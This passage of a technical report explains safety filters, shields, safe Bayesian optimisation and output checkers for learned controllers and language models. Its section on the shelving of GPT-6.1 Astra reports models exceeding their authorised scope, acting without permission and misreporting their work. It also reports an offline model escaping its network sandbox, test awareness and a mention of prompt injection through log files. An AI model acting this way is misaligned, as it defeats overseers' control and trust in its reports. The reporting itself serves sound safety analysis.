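If we know that the unmodelled inflow per step is never more than 1.5, we can subtract this amount from the permitted inflow:

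$$u\le\tfrac12(10-x)-1.5 .$$

At level 8, the limit is now −0.5, so the controller must drain half a unit instead of adding 3. Even with the faulty valve, the level rises only to 9. It can never pass 10, because the controlled and unmodelled inflows together raise it by at most half the remaining margin.

The table shows where the level settles if the controller always asks for more water than the filter permits.

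| Filter | No unmodelled inflow | Unmodelled inflow of 1.5 at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra margin | 10 | 13 |
| With the extra margin | 7 | 10 |

The extra margin therefore reduces usable capacity by 3 units whenever the valve works properly. We could cut this loss to 1.5 units by letting the controller use all of the remaining margin in one step instead of half of it, but it would then make more abrupt changes near the limit.

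Without the extra margin, the level exceeds the limit but doesn't rise for ever, because the rule requires more draining as the excess grows. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves more generally that a system under a disturbance stays in an enlarged version of the safe set.

The margin also works only if the drain can remove 1.5 units per step. If it can remove only 1, a lasting fault raises the level by 0.5 per step even with the drain fully open, and no filter can prevent an overflow.

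Engineers rarely know the largest possible disturbance. Kushwaha and Biron estimate a margin by comparing their model's predictions with recordings that they didn't use to build it and taking a high percentile of the errors that affect $h$. A few errors will still exceed this margin, so the guarantee is statistical.

### Keeping a backup plan

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for a large safe set. At each step, it looks for a complete plan that starts with an action close to the proposed one and ends somewhere known to be safe. In the formulation of Schoellig and colleagues, it solves

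$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{T-1}}\;&\|u_0-u_{\text{des}}\|^2\\
\text{subject to}\;\;& x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\quad g(x_i,u_i)\le0\quad\text{for } i=0,\dots,T-1,\\
& x_T\in S_f ,
\end{aligned}
$$

where $x_0$ is the current state, $g$ represents the constraints, and $S_f$ is a small control-invariant set. For the car, $S_f$ could contain all positions in front of the wall with a speed of zero.

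Suppose the controller keeps requesting a constant 20 m/s. At 70 metres from the wall, the filter permits this for another second, because 50 metres will remain and the car needs only 40 to stop. A second later, it must intervene, because another second at 20 m/s would leave only 30 metres. The smallest sufficient correction is to brake at about 2.3 m/s² for one second. The car is then travelling at 17.7 m/s and is 31.2 metres from the wall, which is exactly its stopping distance, so it has to brake fully from then on.

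The machine carries out only the first action of each plan, and the filter then tries to find a new plan. If it can't, the machine follows the rest of the old plan into the final safe set, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018) proposes. One valid plan at the start is therefore enough to keep the system safe, provided the model is correct.

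A small model error can invalidate the plan. If the car's brakes are 2% weaker than the model assumes, it needs 31.8 metres to stop instead of 31.2. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) deals with such failures by adding a second optimisation problem with relaxed constraints. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back to states from which the original filter works. The method also tightens the original constraints, which for the car would mean planning to stop some distance before the wall.

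These filters can also intervene when there is no danger. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that they check safety using only the backup manoeuvre, not what the controller is about to do. If the car is about to turn into a side road well before the wall, a filter whose only backup is braking will slow it down anyway.

One use of predictive filters is to rule out a learned controller's rare failures. The doctoral thesis *Trustworthy Machine Learning for Controlled Dynamic Systems* (2023) describes an autonomous ship whose operators could adjust how cautiously its learned controller behaved. The ship still occasionally collided in tests, and the thesis then develops a predictive filter for a small ferry, the milliAmpere.

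In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a safety filter corrected the actions proposed by a network that was learning to control a drifting car. At first the corrections were large, but the car still strayed so far from its path that some runs ended early. The corrections later became smaller and less frequent. Training was faster and the average reward was higher with the filter than without it.

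*Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test in which a driver raced a real car around an oval track while a safety filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees). The filter also slowed the car before a bend and kept it on the track when the driver misjudged a turn. However, the filter is learned from simulated trajectories, and an error in the learned part could make it accept an unsafe action. The test is therefore evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show that safety is guaranteed by design.

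### Shields for discrete systems

If a system has a finite number of states, a program can calculate the safe set exactly. Suppose a delivery robot uses one unit of charge per step, each step moves it one unit towards or away from its charger, and it must not run out of charge before it gets back. The program first marks every state in which the robot is away from the charger with no charge left. It then marks every state from which all actions lead to a marked state, such as being two steps away with one unit of charge. It repeats this until it finds no more states to mark. The unmarked states are those in which the charge is at least the distance to the charger.

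A shield blocks every action that could lead to a state marked as unsafe. If a robot is three steps from its charger with four units of charge, the shield blocks any move further away, because the robot would then be four steps away with three units left. The learned component can still choose any of the other actions.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) constructs shields from a formal safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. A shield doesn't depend on how the learning algorithm works, but someone has to supply a model that shows which actions are dangerous. In the paper's experiments, shielded controllers performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

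When outcomes are partly random, avoiding all risk may be impossible or too restrictive, so some shields block only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such shields in a simulated grid world with slippery floors and lava, using thresholds of 1% and 0.1%. At both thresholds, the shielded learner quickly reached a high reward and slipped into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it learned the task reasonably well but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a second task, the learner had to avoid an opponent, and the shield was designed for an opponent that always makes the worst possible move for the learner. The unshielded learner never found a good way to avoid capture, and its reward stayed low.

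*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) reports that its shields added less than 15% to training time, even though the software was not optimised for speed.

### What filtering does to performance

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learner that trains and operates with a "perfect" filter can achieve the same long-run reward as the best safe controller. A perfect filter blocks an action only if it would take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Many researchers have assumed that a filter must make the final controller worse. In the paper's simulations, filtered learners broke no constraints during training and finished with rewards at least as high as those of unfiltered learners.

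Most practical filters are stricter than this. At level 8, the tank could safely take in 2 units if the model is exact, but the half-margin rule permits only 1. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the half-margin rule, and a controller that needs to fill the tank quickly will perform worse under that rule.

A filter can also prevent a system from finishing its task. If a robot heads straight for a round obstacle, the filter may stop it at the edge while the controller keeps commanding it to drive forwards, so the robot stays safe but never reaches its destination. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) describes unwanted resting points of this kind, as well as endless cycles and unbounded paths. Its method adjusts the controller and the filter together to reduce such behaviour.

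Testing a controller with a filter shows little about how safe the controller is alone. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) notes that a controller may constantly propose unsafe actions and still record zero violations, because the filter corrects them all. This doesn't matter while the filter works, but the controller may be dangerous if someone removes the filter or uses the controller on another machine. One remedy is to limit how much the controller can rely on corrections during training. Test reports should include the number and size of the corrections along with the violations.

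### Safe experiments with SafeOpt

A filter needs a model that predicts what an action will do, and engineers may not have one when they tune a machine. For example, they may not know which settings of a drone's flight controller would make it crash. Safe Bayesian optimisation looks for good settings by experiment while trying to avoid unsafe ones. The best-known method is SafeOpt. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applied it to a real four-rotor drone.

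SafeOpt starts with at least one setting that is known to be safe. After each experiment, it updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every setting $a$ an estimated score $\mu_t(a)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_t(a)$. The lower confidence bound is

$$\ell_t(a)=\mu_t(a)-\beta_t\,\sigma_t(a),$$

where $\beta_t$ sets how cautious the method is. SafeOpt also assumes that the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of the setting. It then considers a new setting $a'$ safe if some setting $a$ in the current safe set satisfies

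$$\ell_t(a)-L\,|a-a'|\ge J_{\min},$$

where $J_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable score.

Suppose the drone needs a score of at least 5, the lower bound at setting 2 is 7, and $L$ is 4. All settings from 1.5 to 2.5 are then safe to try. From the settings in this range that might be the best or might reveal more safe settings, SafeOpt tests the one with the greatest uncertainty. If an experiment at 2.5 gives a lower bound of 8, the safe range extends to 3.25.

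The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting. This requires a valid $\beta_t$, for which Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the formula

$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac1\delta\det\!\big(I+\tfrac1\lambda K_t\big)\Big)} .$$

Here $R$ limits the measurement noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the model, and the matrix $K_t$ describes how similar the tested settings are. The problem is $B$, an upper bound on the norm of the unknown score function. Roughly, the norm is large if the function varies more sharply than the model expects.

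Fiedler and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no way to derive $B$ from what they know about a real machine. Engineers can't find it by trial and error either, because the trials could be unsafe. A very large value can make the method so cautious that it never leaves its starting point. As far as Fiedler and colleagues know, every earlier implementation had instead set $\beta_t$ by a rule of thumb, often to a constant such as 2 or 3, which loses the guarantee.

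They measured the consequences by running SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function. For the calculated values of $\beta_t$, they set $\delta$ to 1%, which allows about 100 unsafe runs.

| Choice of $\beta_t$ | Runs with an unsafe experiment |
|---|---|
| Always 2 | 2,862 |
| Calculated with a norm bound that is too low | 1,338 |
| Calculated with the true norm | 0 |

The theorem is therefore sound, but it relies on a number that is available only for artificial functions.

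### Replacing the smoothness assumption

Fiedler and colleagues propose a method called LoSBO, which doesn't use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. It needs the limit $L$ on how fast the score can change and a limit $E$ on the measurement error. After measuring a score $y$ at setting $a$, it adds every setting $a'$ with

$$y-E-L\,|a-a'|\ge J_{\min}$$

to the safe set. The true score at $a$ is at least $y-E$, and it can fall by at most $L\,|a-a'|$ on the way to $a'$, so the score at $a'$ is acceptable. For a measurement of 8 with an error of at most 0.5, the drone can safely try settings up to 0.625 away.

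This is a guarantee by design and involves no probability. The learned model only chooses which safe setting to test next, so a poor model can waste experiments but can't cause an unsafe one. The tradeoff is that there is no proof LoSBO will explore enough to find the best safe setting, although it performed well in Fiedler and colleagues' tests.

The safety guarantee now depends on $L$ and $E$. If the drone's score can actually change by 6 per unit, a setting 0.625 away might score only 3.75. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), a shorter paper for control engineers, suggests deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations. It leaves users to judge whether the assumption is reasonable for their machine.

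*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the norm but estimates an upper bound for it from the data. The method generates many random functions that fit the measurements so far and uses their norms to choose the bound. It tuned a controller for a real inverted pendulum. But the proof assumes that the norm of the real score function behaves like a random draw from the same distribution as the norms of the generated functions. An engineer can't easily check this assumption, though it may be more plausible than the uncertain one it replaces.

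If the score has an explicit formula, both assumptions may be unnecessary. *Bayesian Optimisation with Formal Guarantees* (2021) combines the search with a constraint solver that can prove properties of the formula. The proof applies to the formula, which may not describe the machine accurately.

### Google's data-centre cooling

Data centres use a lot of electricity for cooling, and their many fans, pumps and chillers affect each other in complicated ways. In 2016, Google reported that recommendations from neural networks had reduced cooling energy by 40%. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Lazic and colleagues criticised this claim two years later because it wasn't peer reviewed and others couldn't reproduce it. Work by Lazic's team at Google's data centres, which was better documented, reduced costs by 17.9%.

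Lazic and colleagues' controller set fan speeds and water flow. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains that the controller first learned a simple linear model of the data centre by making random changes within safe limits. It then used this model to plan ahead, replanning at every step to correct for model errors and disturbances. This resembles a predictive filter, but planning with a learned model doesn't by itself guarantee that the real temperatures stay within their limits.

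In 2018, Google also described a system that controlled cooling directly instead of advising operators. It discarded actions for which its networks' predictions were too uncertain. The data centre's local control system checked the remaining actions against limits set by the operators, who could take back control at any time. If something went wrong, the system returned to conventional control.

These operational safeguards make accidents less likely and limit how long a bad controller can act, but they don't guarantee that the temperature will stay below a given level. A fan speed can be within its permitted range and still be too low for the heat that the servers produce ten minutes later. Proving that the temperature will stay below that level would require a model of how the rooms warm up, bounds on the model's errors and on changes in server load, and a control-invariant set of temperatures.

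Later systems have used similar learning methods. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 paper by Zhan and colleagues, who trained a controller on recorded data and reported energy savings of 14 to 21% when it ran in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) mentions learned models that very large data centres use to adjust temperature settings and detect unreasonable operating conditions. The reported savings are not evidence of a safety guarantee.

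Returning to conventional control works only if the system changes slowly enough. Suppose a server room is 5 degrees below its limit and warms by 1 degree a minute after a bad action. The conventional controller has 5 minutes to restore the cooling. If it needs 8 minutes, it has to take over while the room is at least 8 degrees below the limit.

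## How general-purpose generative models differ

A cooling controller outputs a few numbers, such as fan speeds and water flows, and a simple program can check each one against a limit. A company could instead give the job to a general-purpose generative model, such as a large language model that writes text and code and operates other software. This model might adjust the fans, but it might also email a supplier, edit the control software or switch off a temperature alarm, and a check on fan speeds would not catch those other actions.

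The table compares such a model with a dispatch network that ends in a projection layer.

| | Dispatch network with a projection layer | Language model with software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outputs | One number per generator | Any text, code or tool call |
| Desired property | Supply meets demand and every limit holds | The model does what the user wants and nothing the user would forbid |
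| Evidence | A proof that covers every output of the network | Tests on a sample of tasks |
| Authority | Can set generators within their limits | Can do whatever its account permits |

Projection works because the feasible dispatches form a simple shape, so a program can calculate which of them is nearest to any pair of numbers. No comparable calculation can find the harmless email nearest to a harmful one. The number of possible outputs is not the main difficulty, since even a single real number has infinitely many possible values.

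Some properties of text, such as a limit of 200 words, are easy to state formally, but it is much harder to state what a user wants. Someone who asks a model to free up disk space probably wants it to delete temporary files but not family photos, although the request doesn't say so.

A model's authority depends on the software around it. If a language model can only propose a dispatch, and a projection layer corrects the proposal before it reaches the generators, it has no more authority than the dispatch network.

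### Language models as direct solvers

A language model can answer an optimisation problem without a solver by writing out a value for each variable. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 problems, 20 from each of ten areas of business planning. Each model received a description of each problem in words and had one attempt at it. A program then checked every constraint and compared the answer with an optimum that a commercial solver had proved.

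GPT-5.2-pro gave feasible answers to 65% of the problems, the most of any model. The others ranged from 44.5% (Gemini 3 Pro Preview) to 64% (GPT-5.2). The objective values of feasible answers averaged between 89% and 96% of the optimum, depending on the model. But no model gave feasible answers within 0.1% of the optimum for more than 30.5% of the problems.

The results also varied greatly between areas. The table shows six of the ten, with the first two columns averaged over all six models.

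| Area | Feasible | Feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum | Median gap of feasible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location | 85.0% | 0% | 9.4% |
| Production mix | 83.3% | 56.7% | 0.03% |
| Shift scheduling | 70.8% | 42.5% | 0.00% |
| Vehicle routing | 41.7% | 0% | 9.9% |
| Bin packing | 26.7% | 14.2% | 0.00% |
| Crew assignment | 0.8% | 0% | 7.0% (one answer) |

The models also gave wrong objective values for their own answers on 20 to 34 of the 200 problems. GPT-5.2-pro once gave a value 2.3 times the true one. A program can easily recalculate these values, so there is no need to rely on the model's figure.

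Tso and colleagues don't give the number of variables in their problems. Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, varied this number to see how it affects reliability. In one task, a transmitter divides a power budget among radio channels to send as much data as possible. If $f_i$ is the noise level of channel $i$, relative to its signal strength, the best power for that channel is

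$$x_i=\max(\mu-f_i,\,0),$$

where $\mu$ is the number that makes the powers add up to the budget. For two channels with noise levels of 1 and 3 and a budget of 4, $\mu$ is 4 and the powers are 3 and 1.

In another task, projection, the model had to find the nearest point that satisfied one equation and one inequality and had no negative entries. Guo and Bereyhi tried 30 random problems of each size. Where they allowed five attempts, a program reported the errors to the model after each failed attempt.

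| Task | Model | Attempts allowed | Variables | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing power | o4-mini | 1 | 90 | About 50% |
| | o4-mini | 5 | 130 | Over 50% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1 | 170 | Over 50% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 200 | Over 90% |
| Projection | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 30 | 93.3% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 5 | 60 | 13.3% |

The projection figures allow an error of 0.001 in the equation. Most valid projections were also optimal, so the main difficulty was accurate arithmetic. In the power task, wrong answers to smaller problems often had the right pattern but slightly exceeded the budget. On larger problems, the models often returned a list of the wrong length. Πnet handled problems with 1,000 variables in milliseconds.

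These failure rates may no longer apply to the best models. Guo and Bereyhi used two lighter models from 2025, and the newest model in *ConstraintBench*, Claude Opus 4.6, dates from February 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a much stronger model, reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. Such a model may also do far better at direct optimisation.

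Even a perfect test score does not guarantee that a model will always give feasible answers. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (2025) reports that its language model gave feasible answers to all its vehicle routing test problems, at every size. If a model answers 1,000 random dispatch problems without a violation, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a model with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time. This estimate assumes that the real problems resemble the test problems and that nobody updates the model.

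### Enforcing constraints on generated text

In the power task, a short program can still guarantee by design that the allocation is feasible, whatever the language model writes. The program reads the first $K$ numbers in the model's reply, where $K$ is the number of channels. It fills any missing places with zeros and replaces negative numbers with zero. If the total exceeds the budget, it scales all the numbers down by the same factor to meet the budget. A feasible allocation can still be useless, since a reply without any numbers gives every channel zero power.

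A more common technique restricts the text while the model is writing it. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it gives every possible next token a probability. Grammar-restricted decoding sets the probability to zero for every token that would make a valid text impossible. If $p(v\mid s)$ is the model's probability for token $v$ after the text $s$, and $L$ is the set of valid texts, the restricted probability is

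$$q(v\mid s)\;\propto\;p(v\mid s)\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\,sv\text{ is the beginning of some text in }L\,\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Every finished text is then in $L$, even if the model is untrained.

The guarantee covers only what the grammar expresses. If the grammar requires two numbers labelled $p_1$ and $p_2$, the model can still write 95 and 25, which is 20 MW more than the two generators should produce. In *ConstraintBench*, Tso and colleagues used structured output, which makes models answer in a given format, for all six models. The models still put items into bins that did not exist. A grammar that listed the permitted bin names would have prevented this error, but it would not have prevented the models from overfilling a real bin.

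A grammar can enforce numerical constraints if there are few possible answers. In whole megawatts, the two generators have only 41 feasible dispatches, from (40, 60) to (80, 20). A grammar could list them all, so every finished answer would be feasible. A large grid has far too many combinations to list.

The restriction can also hide the fact that a problem has no solution. If demand is 150 MW, no feasible dispatch exists, but a grammar that allows only two numbers forces the model to give a dispatch anyway. The guarantee also applies only to finished texts. In 18 of the 1,200 runs in *ConstraintBench*, the model used up its token limit on reasoning and never gave an answer.

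### Projecting the samples of a diffusion model

Diffusion models, which generate most AI images, can also produce plans, designs and dispatches. They start with random numbers and remove noise in many small steps. If the constraints describe a closed, convex set $\mathcal Y$, we can add a projection to each step:

$$y_{t-1}=\Pi_{\mathcal Y}\big(D_\theta(y_t,t)+\sigma_t\,\xi_t\big).$$

Here $D_\theta$ is the network's less noisy version of the current sample $y_t$, $\xi_t$ is fresh random noise, and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The last operation is a projection, so the final sample satisfies the constraints for any weights $\theta$, up to the projection's numerical tolerance.

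Projecting only the finished sample would give the same guarantee but could distort the results more. For example, if half of the unconstrained samples for the two generators lay beyond (80, 20), half of the final answers would be exactly (80, 20). Projecting at every step lets later steps respond to the correction, but it takes more computation and can still change the distribution.

Projection can give an image a required average brightness, but it can't ensure that the image shows a cat, because nobody has a formula for the set of all cat pictures. Brightness is also harder to control in generators that work on a compressed version of the image. The constraint applies to the output of a second network that decompresses the image, so the compressed versions that satisfy it may not form a convex set.

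A generative model can have a guarantee by design if someone can write down the property and build a structure that enforces it. An ordinary dispatch network is not a generative model, but it still has no such guarantee without an output layer that enforces the property.

### Properties that need a classifier

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, consider properties that no formula describes, such as whether a chatbot's reply is harmless. The user sets a limit $r$ on the probability of a violation, and the method selects replies that satisfy

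$$\Pr(\text{the reply is harmful}\mid o)\le r,$$

where $o$ is the verdict of a second network trained to recognise harmful text. The classifier makes mistakes, so the method measures its reliability on examples with known labels. Suppose it calls 1,000 of these examples harmless and 4 of them are actually harmful. This suggests a risk of about 0.4%, which would be acceptable if the limit were 1% but not if it were 0.1%. Kim and colleagues deliberately overestimate the risk because the labelled examples also influence training.

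The probability provably stays within the limit under certain conditions. The number of labelled examples needed is inversely proportional to the limit, so a limit ten times as strict requires ten times as many. This guarantee is statistical, and it doesn't cover any kind of harm that the people labelling the examples overlook.

### Translating a problem from words into mathematics

A language model can also translate a description of a problem into a formal model and leave the calculation to a solver. Tso and colleagues consider this more reliable than direct solving for most applications. The solver can prove that its answer is optimal, but the proof applies only to the problem as the language model formulated it.

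Suppose an operator adds that the second generator must produce at least 30 MW, and the language model writes $p_2\le30$ instead of $p_2\ge30$. The solver returns (80, 20), which costs 2,200 dollars an hour, and a price of 30 dollars per MWh correctly certifies that this is optimal for the problem as written. The correct answer to the operator's problem is (70, 30), which costs 2,300 dollars an hour.

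Tests can miss such errors. Benchmarks for this task usually run the generated code and compare the optimal value with a reference value. Suppose the second generator must produce at least 10 MW, and the language model leaves out this rule. At a demand of 100 MW, the answer is (80, 20) with or without the rule, so the code passes a test at that demand. At 85 MW, the solver returns (80, 5), which breaks the rule, instead of (75, 10).

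Measuring how often models misread a problem is also difficult. *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* compared its direct method with LLMOPT and DRoC, which use language models to write programs that call a solver. Their rate of finding feasible answers fell to between 5% and 9% on large vehicle-routing problems. But the failures, over 90% of cases, include correct formulations that were too slow to solve within the time limit, so the failure rate is not the rate of misreading. The measure can also miss misread constraints that do not affect the test answer.

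The reference answers may be wrong too. Tso and colleagues cite reports of data-quality problems in two earlier benchmarks, IndustryOR and OptMATH. Their own facility-location example also appears inconsistent. Exactly one centre must serve each car dealership, but the printed mathematical formulation lets several centres share a dealership.

For example, suppose two customers each need 60 units. One centre can supply up to 100 units at 1 dollar each, and another can supply any amount at 2 dollars each. The lowest cost is 180 dollars if each customer must use a single centre, but 140 dollars if customers can split their orders between centres. A model that gave the best single-centre answer would appear to be 29% above the optimum if it were compared with the 140-dollar solution. If the benchmark's solver used the printed formulation, this mismatch could explain part of the 9.4% median gap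 in facility location.

### Language models as predictors for online algorithms

An online algorithm with a robustness guarantee can safely use a forecast from a language model, because the bound holds for any forecast. In the ski-rental example with $\lambda=\tfrac12$, the skier pays less than three times the optimal cost, however wrong the model's forecast of the season's length is. The software only has to turn every reply into a valid number, for example by using zero when a reply doesn't contain one.

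The theorem allows for a wrong forecast but assumes that the problem's data, such as the price of the skis, are correct. The guarantee can therefore fail if the language model also supplies those data. Suppose it extracts the price from an advertisement as 10 dollars instead of 100. If the forecast is for a long season, the skier following the rule will now buy on day 5. If the season ends that day, she will have paid 104 dollars when renting would have cost 5, which is more than 20 times the optimum.

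Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between a model that predicts and one that extracts structured data from text. They argue that in the second case a guarantee holds only if it allows for arbitrary outputs or if a check enforces its assumptions. A check that the price lies between 5 and 500 dollars would not catch the error above.

Guarantees of good performance need more than robustness. Zhao and colleagues cite work on data streams by Nagawanshi and colleagues, whose theorem assumes a predictor that can identify the most important items. Nagawanshi and colleagues used ChatGPT and Gemini, among others, in their experiments, but did not prove that either satisfies this assumption on every stream. Zhao and colleagues found no work that proves such an assumption for any particular language model.

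It is also hard to decide how far to trust a given forecast. The probability that a language model assigns to a sentence is not the probability that the sentence is true. Several replies to the same question may agree and still be wrong. An attacker can also plant instructions in outside text that the model reads, such as a log file. The robustness bound also covers this attack if the model can only supply a forecast, but not if it can run commands.

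### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies want language models to do long tasks with little supervision, which requires the models to stay within the scope the user has authorised. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission. It also gave up less readily on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

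OpenAI discovered these problems by testing, and the results of such tests depend on the situations they cover. After its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. But Mint reports that in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports separate tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it declines to exploit a planted weakness. A good result on one test doesn't imply a good result on another.

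Each new version also needs new tests. A projection layer keeps a dispatch feasible after retraining, but GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on scope even though its predecessor had scored 0% on OpenAI's test. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes passages of the system card in which OpenAI says the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its score may not predict its behaviour in use.

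The surrounding system can enforce some limits on scope instead. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection can't send anything to the internet, whatever text it produces, but the connection must really be absent. Mint describes an incident on 20 September 2026 in which another OpenAI model, which was supposed to be working offline, used a weakness in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach a public chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off internet access limits where a model can send data, but the model can still delete files that its user wanted to keep.

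## Generated candidates accepted only after a check

Cutting off a model's internet access limits what its outputs can do. Another precaution is to let the model output anything but check each output before anyone uses it. One program proposes candidates, and a second, the checker, accepts or rejects each one. Papers usually call the first program a generator, but "proposer" avoids confusion with the two power generators. The proposer can be a language model, a small neural network or even a random number generator.

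Suppose a language model proposes dispatches for a demand of 100 MW, and the operator wants a feasible dispatch within 2% of the optimum. A price of 30 dollars per MWh certifies that no feasible dispatch costs less than 2,200 dollars an hour. The checker can therefore accept any feasible dispatch that costs at most 2,244 dollars an hour.

| Proposal | What the checker finds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
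| (95, 25) | The total is 120 MW and the first generator is over its limit | Reject |
| (60, 40) | Feasible, but costs 2,400 dollars | Reject |
| (78, 22) | Feasible and costs 2,220 dollars | Accept |

The operator receives only the third proposal. After a rejection, the system can send the checker's findings back to the model and ask for another proposal, run a classical solver as a fallback, or return no answer.

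Let $C(x,y)$ be 1 if the checker accepts answer $y$ to problem $x$, and let $S(x,y)$ be the specification. The checker is sound if

$$C(x,y)=1\;\Longrightarrow\;S(x,y)\qquad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y .$$

If candidates are released only after a check confirms that they satisfy the specification, every released answer satisfies it. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the candidates were generated, so it still holds if someone retrains or replaces the model that proposes them. Proof logs, which some solvers keep, work on the same principle.

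Soundness doesn't ensure that the system releases an answer, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. For example, a checker would have rejected all but one of the language models' 120 crew assignments in *ConstraintBench*. A projection layer always returns an answer, but its designer needs a way to construct the nearest feasible point. A checker only has to determine whether a proposed answer is acceptable, which is possible for many more problems.

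The guarantee also covers only what the specification contains. If the first power generator was running at 50 MW five minutes ago and can change its output by at most 10 MW in that time, it can't deliver 78 MW now. The checker above would still accept (78, 22), because its specification doesn't include that limit.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used this arrangement to search for mathematical objects. A language model rewrote a short Python function, a program scored the result, and the best functions went into the prompts for the next round. One of these functions constructed a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, counting lines that wrap round its edges. The largest such set previously known had 496 points.

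*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to FunSearch. FunSearch changed a single function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language. FunSearch used millions of model outputs, and each evaluation could take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of outputs, and each evaluation can run for hours on many machines.

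The user supplies a starting program and an evaluation function that scores candidates. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the language model then "mutates" some of the better programs to create new ones. The system scores each new program with the evaluation function, usually starting with small, easy tests so that it spends little computing time on bad programs. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which is about computing on encrypted data, only the top-ranked correct programs return to the database. A rejected program uses some computing time but does no other harm.

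This approach works only for tasks that a program can evaluate, so it excludes tasks that need manual experiments. Writing a good evaluation can also take a long time. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that best guided AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres

Sometimes the surrounding software makes it unnecessary to check whether evolved code is correct. Google's scheduler, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. It first finds the machines that are able to run a job, and a function that AlphaEvolve discovered then helps to rank them. If the job would use a share $c$ of a machine's free processor capacity and a share $m$ of its free memory, the machine's score is

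$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right),$$

and a higher score is better. The last two terms penalise machines on which the job would use up one resource much faster than the other.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 4 free processors and 8 GB has $c=m=\tfrac12$ and a score of −3. A machine with 2 free processors and 16 GB has $c=1$, $m=\tfrac14$ and a score of −5.5. The job goes to the first machine, which still has 2 processors and 4 GB free for another job. The second machine would have had 12 GB left but no free processors.

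Borg's design ensures that every assignment is valid, so a bad formula could waste capacity but couldn't send a job to a machine that can't run it. The formula is like a learned branching rule in this respect. Novikov and colleagues report that the new formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. They tested it in a simulator on past workloads and measured the saving again after deployment.

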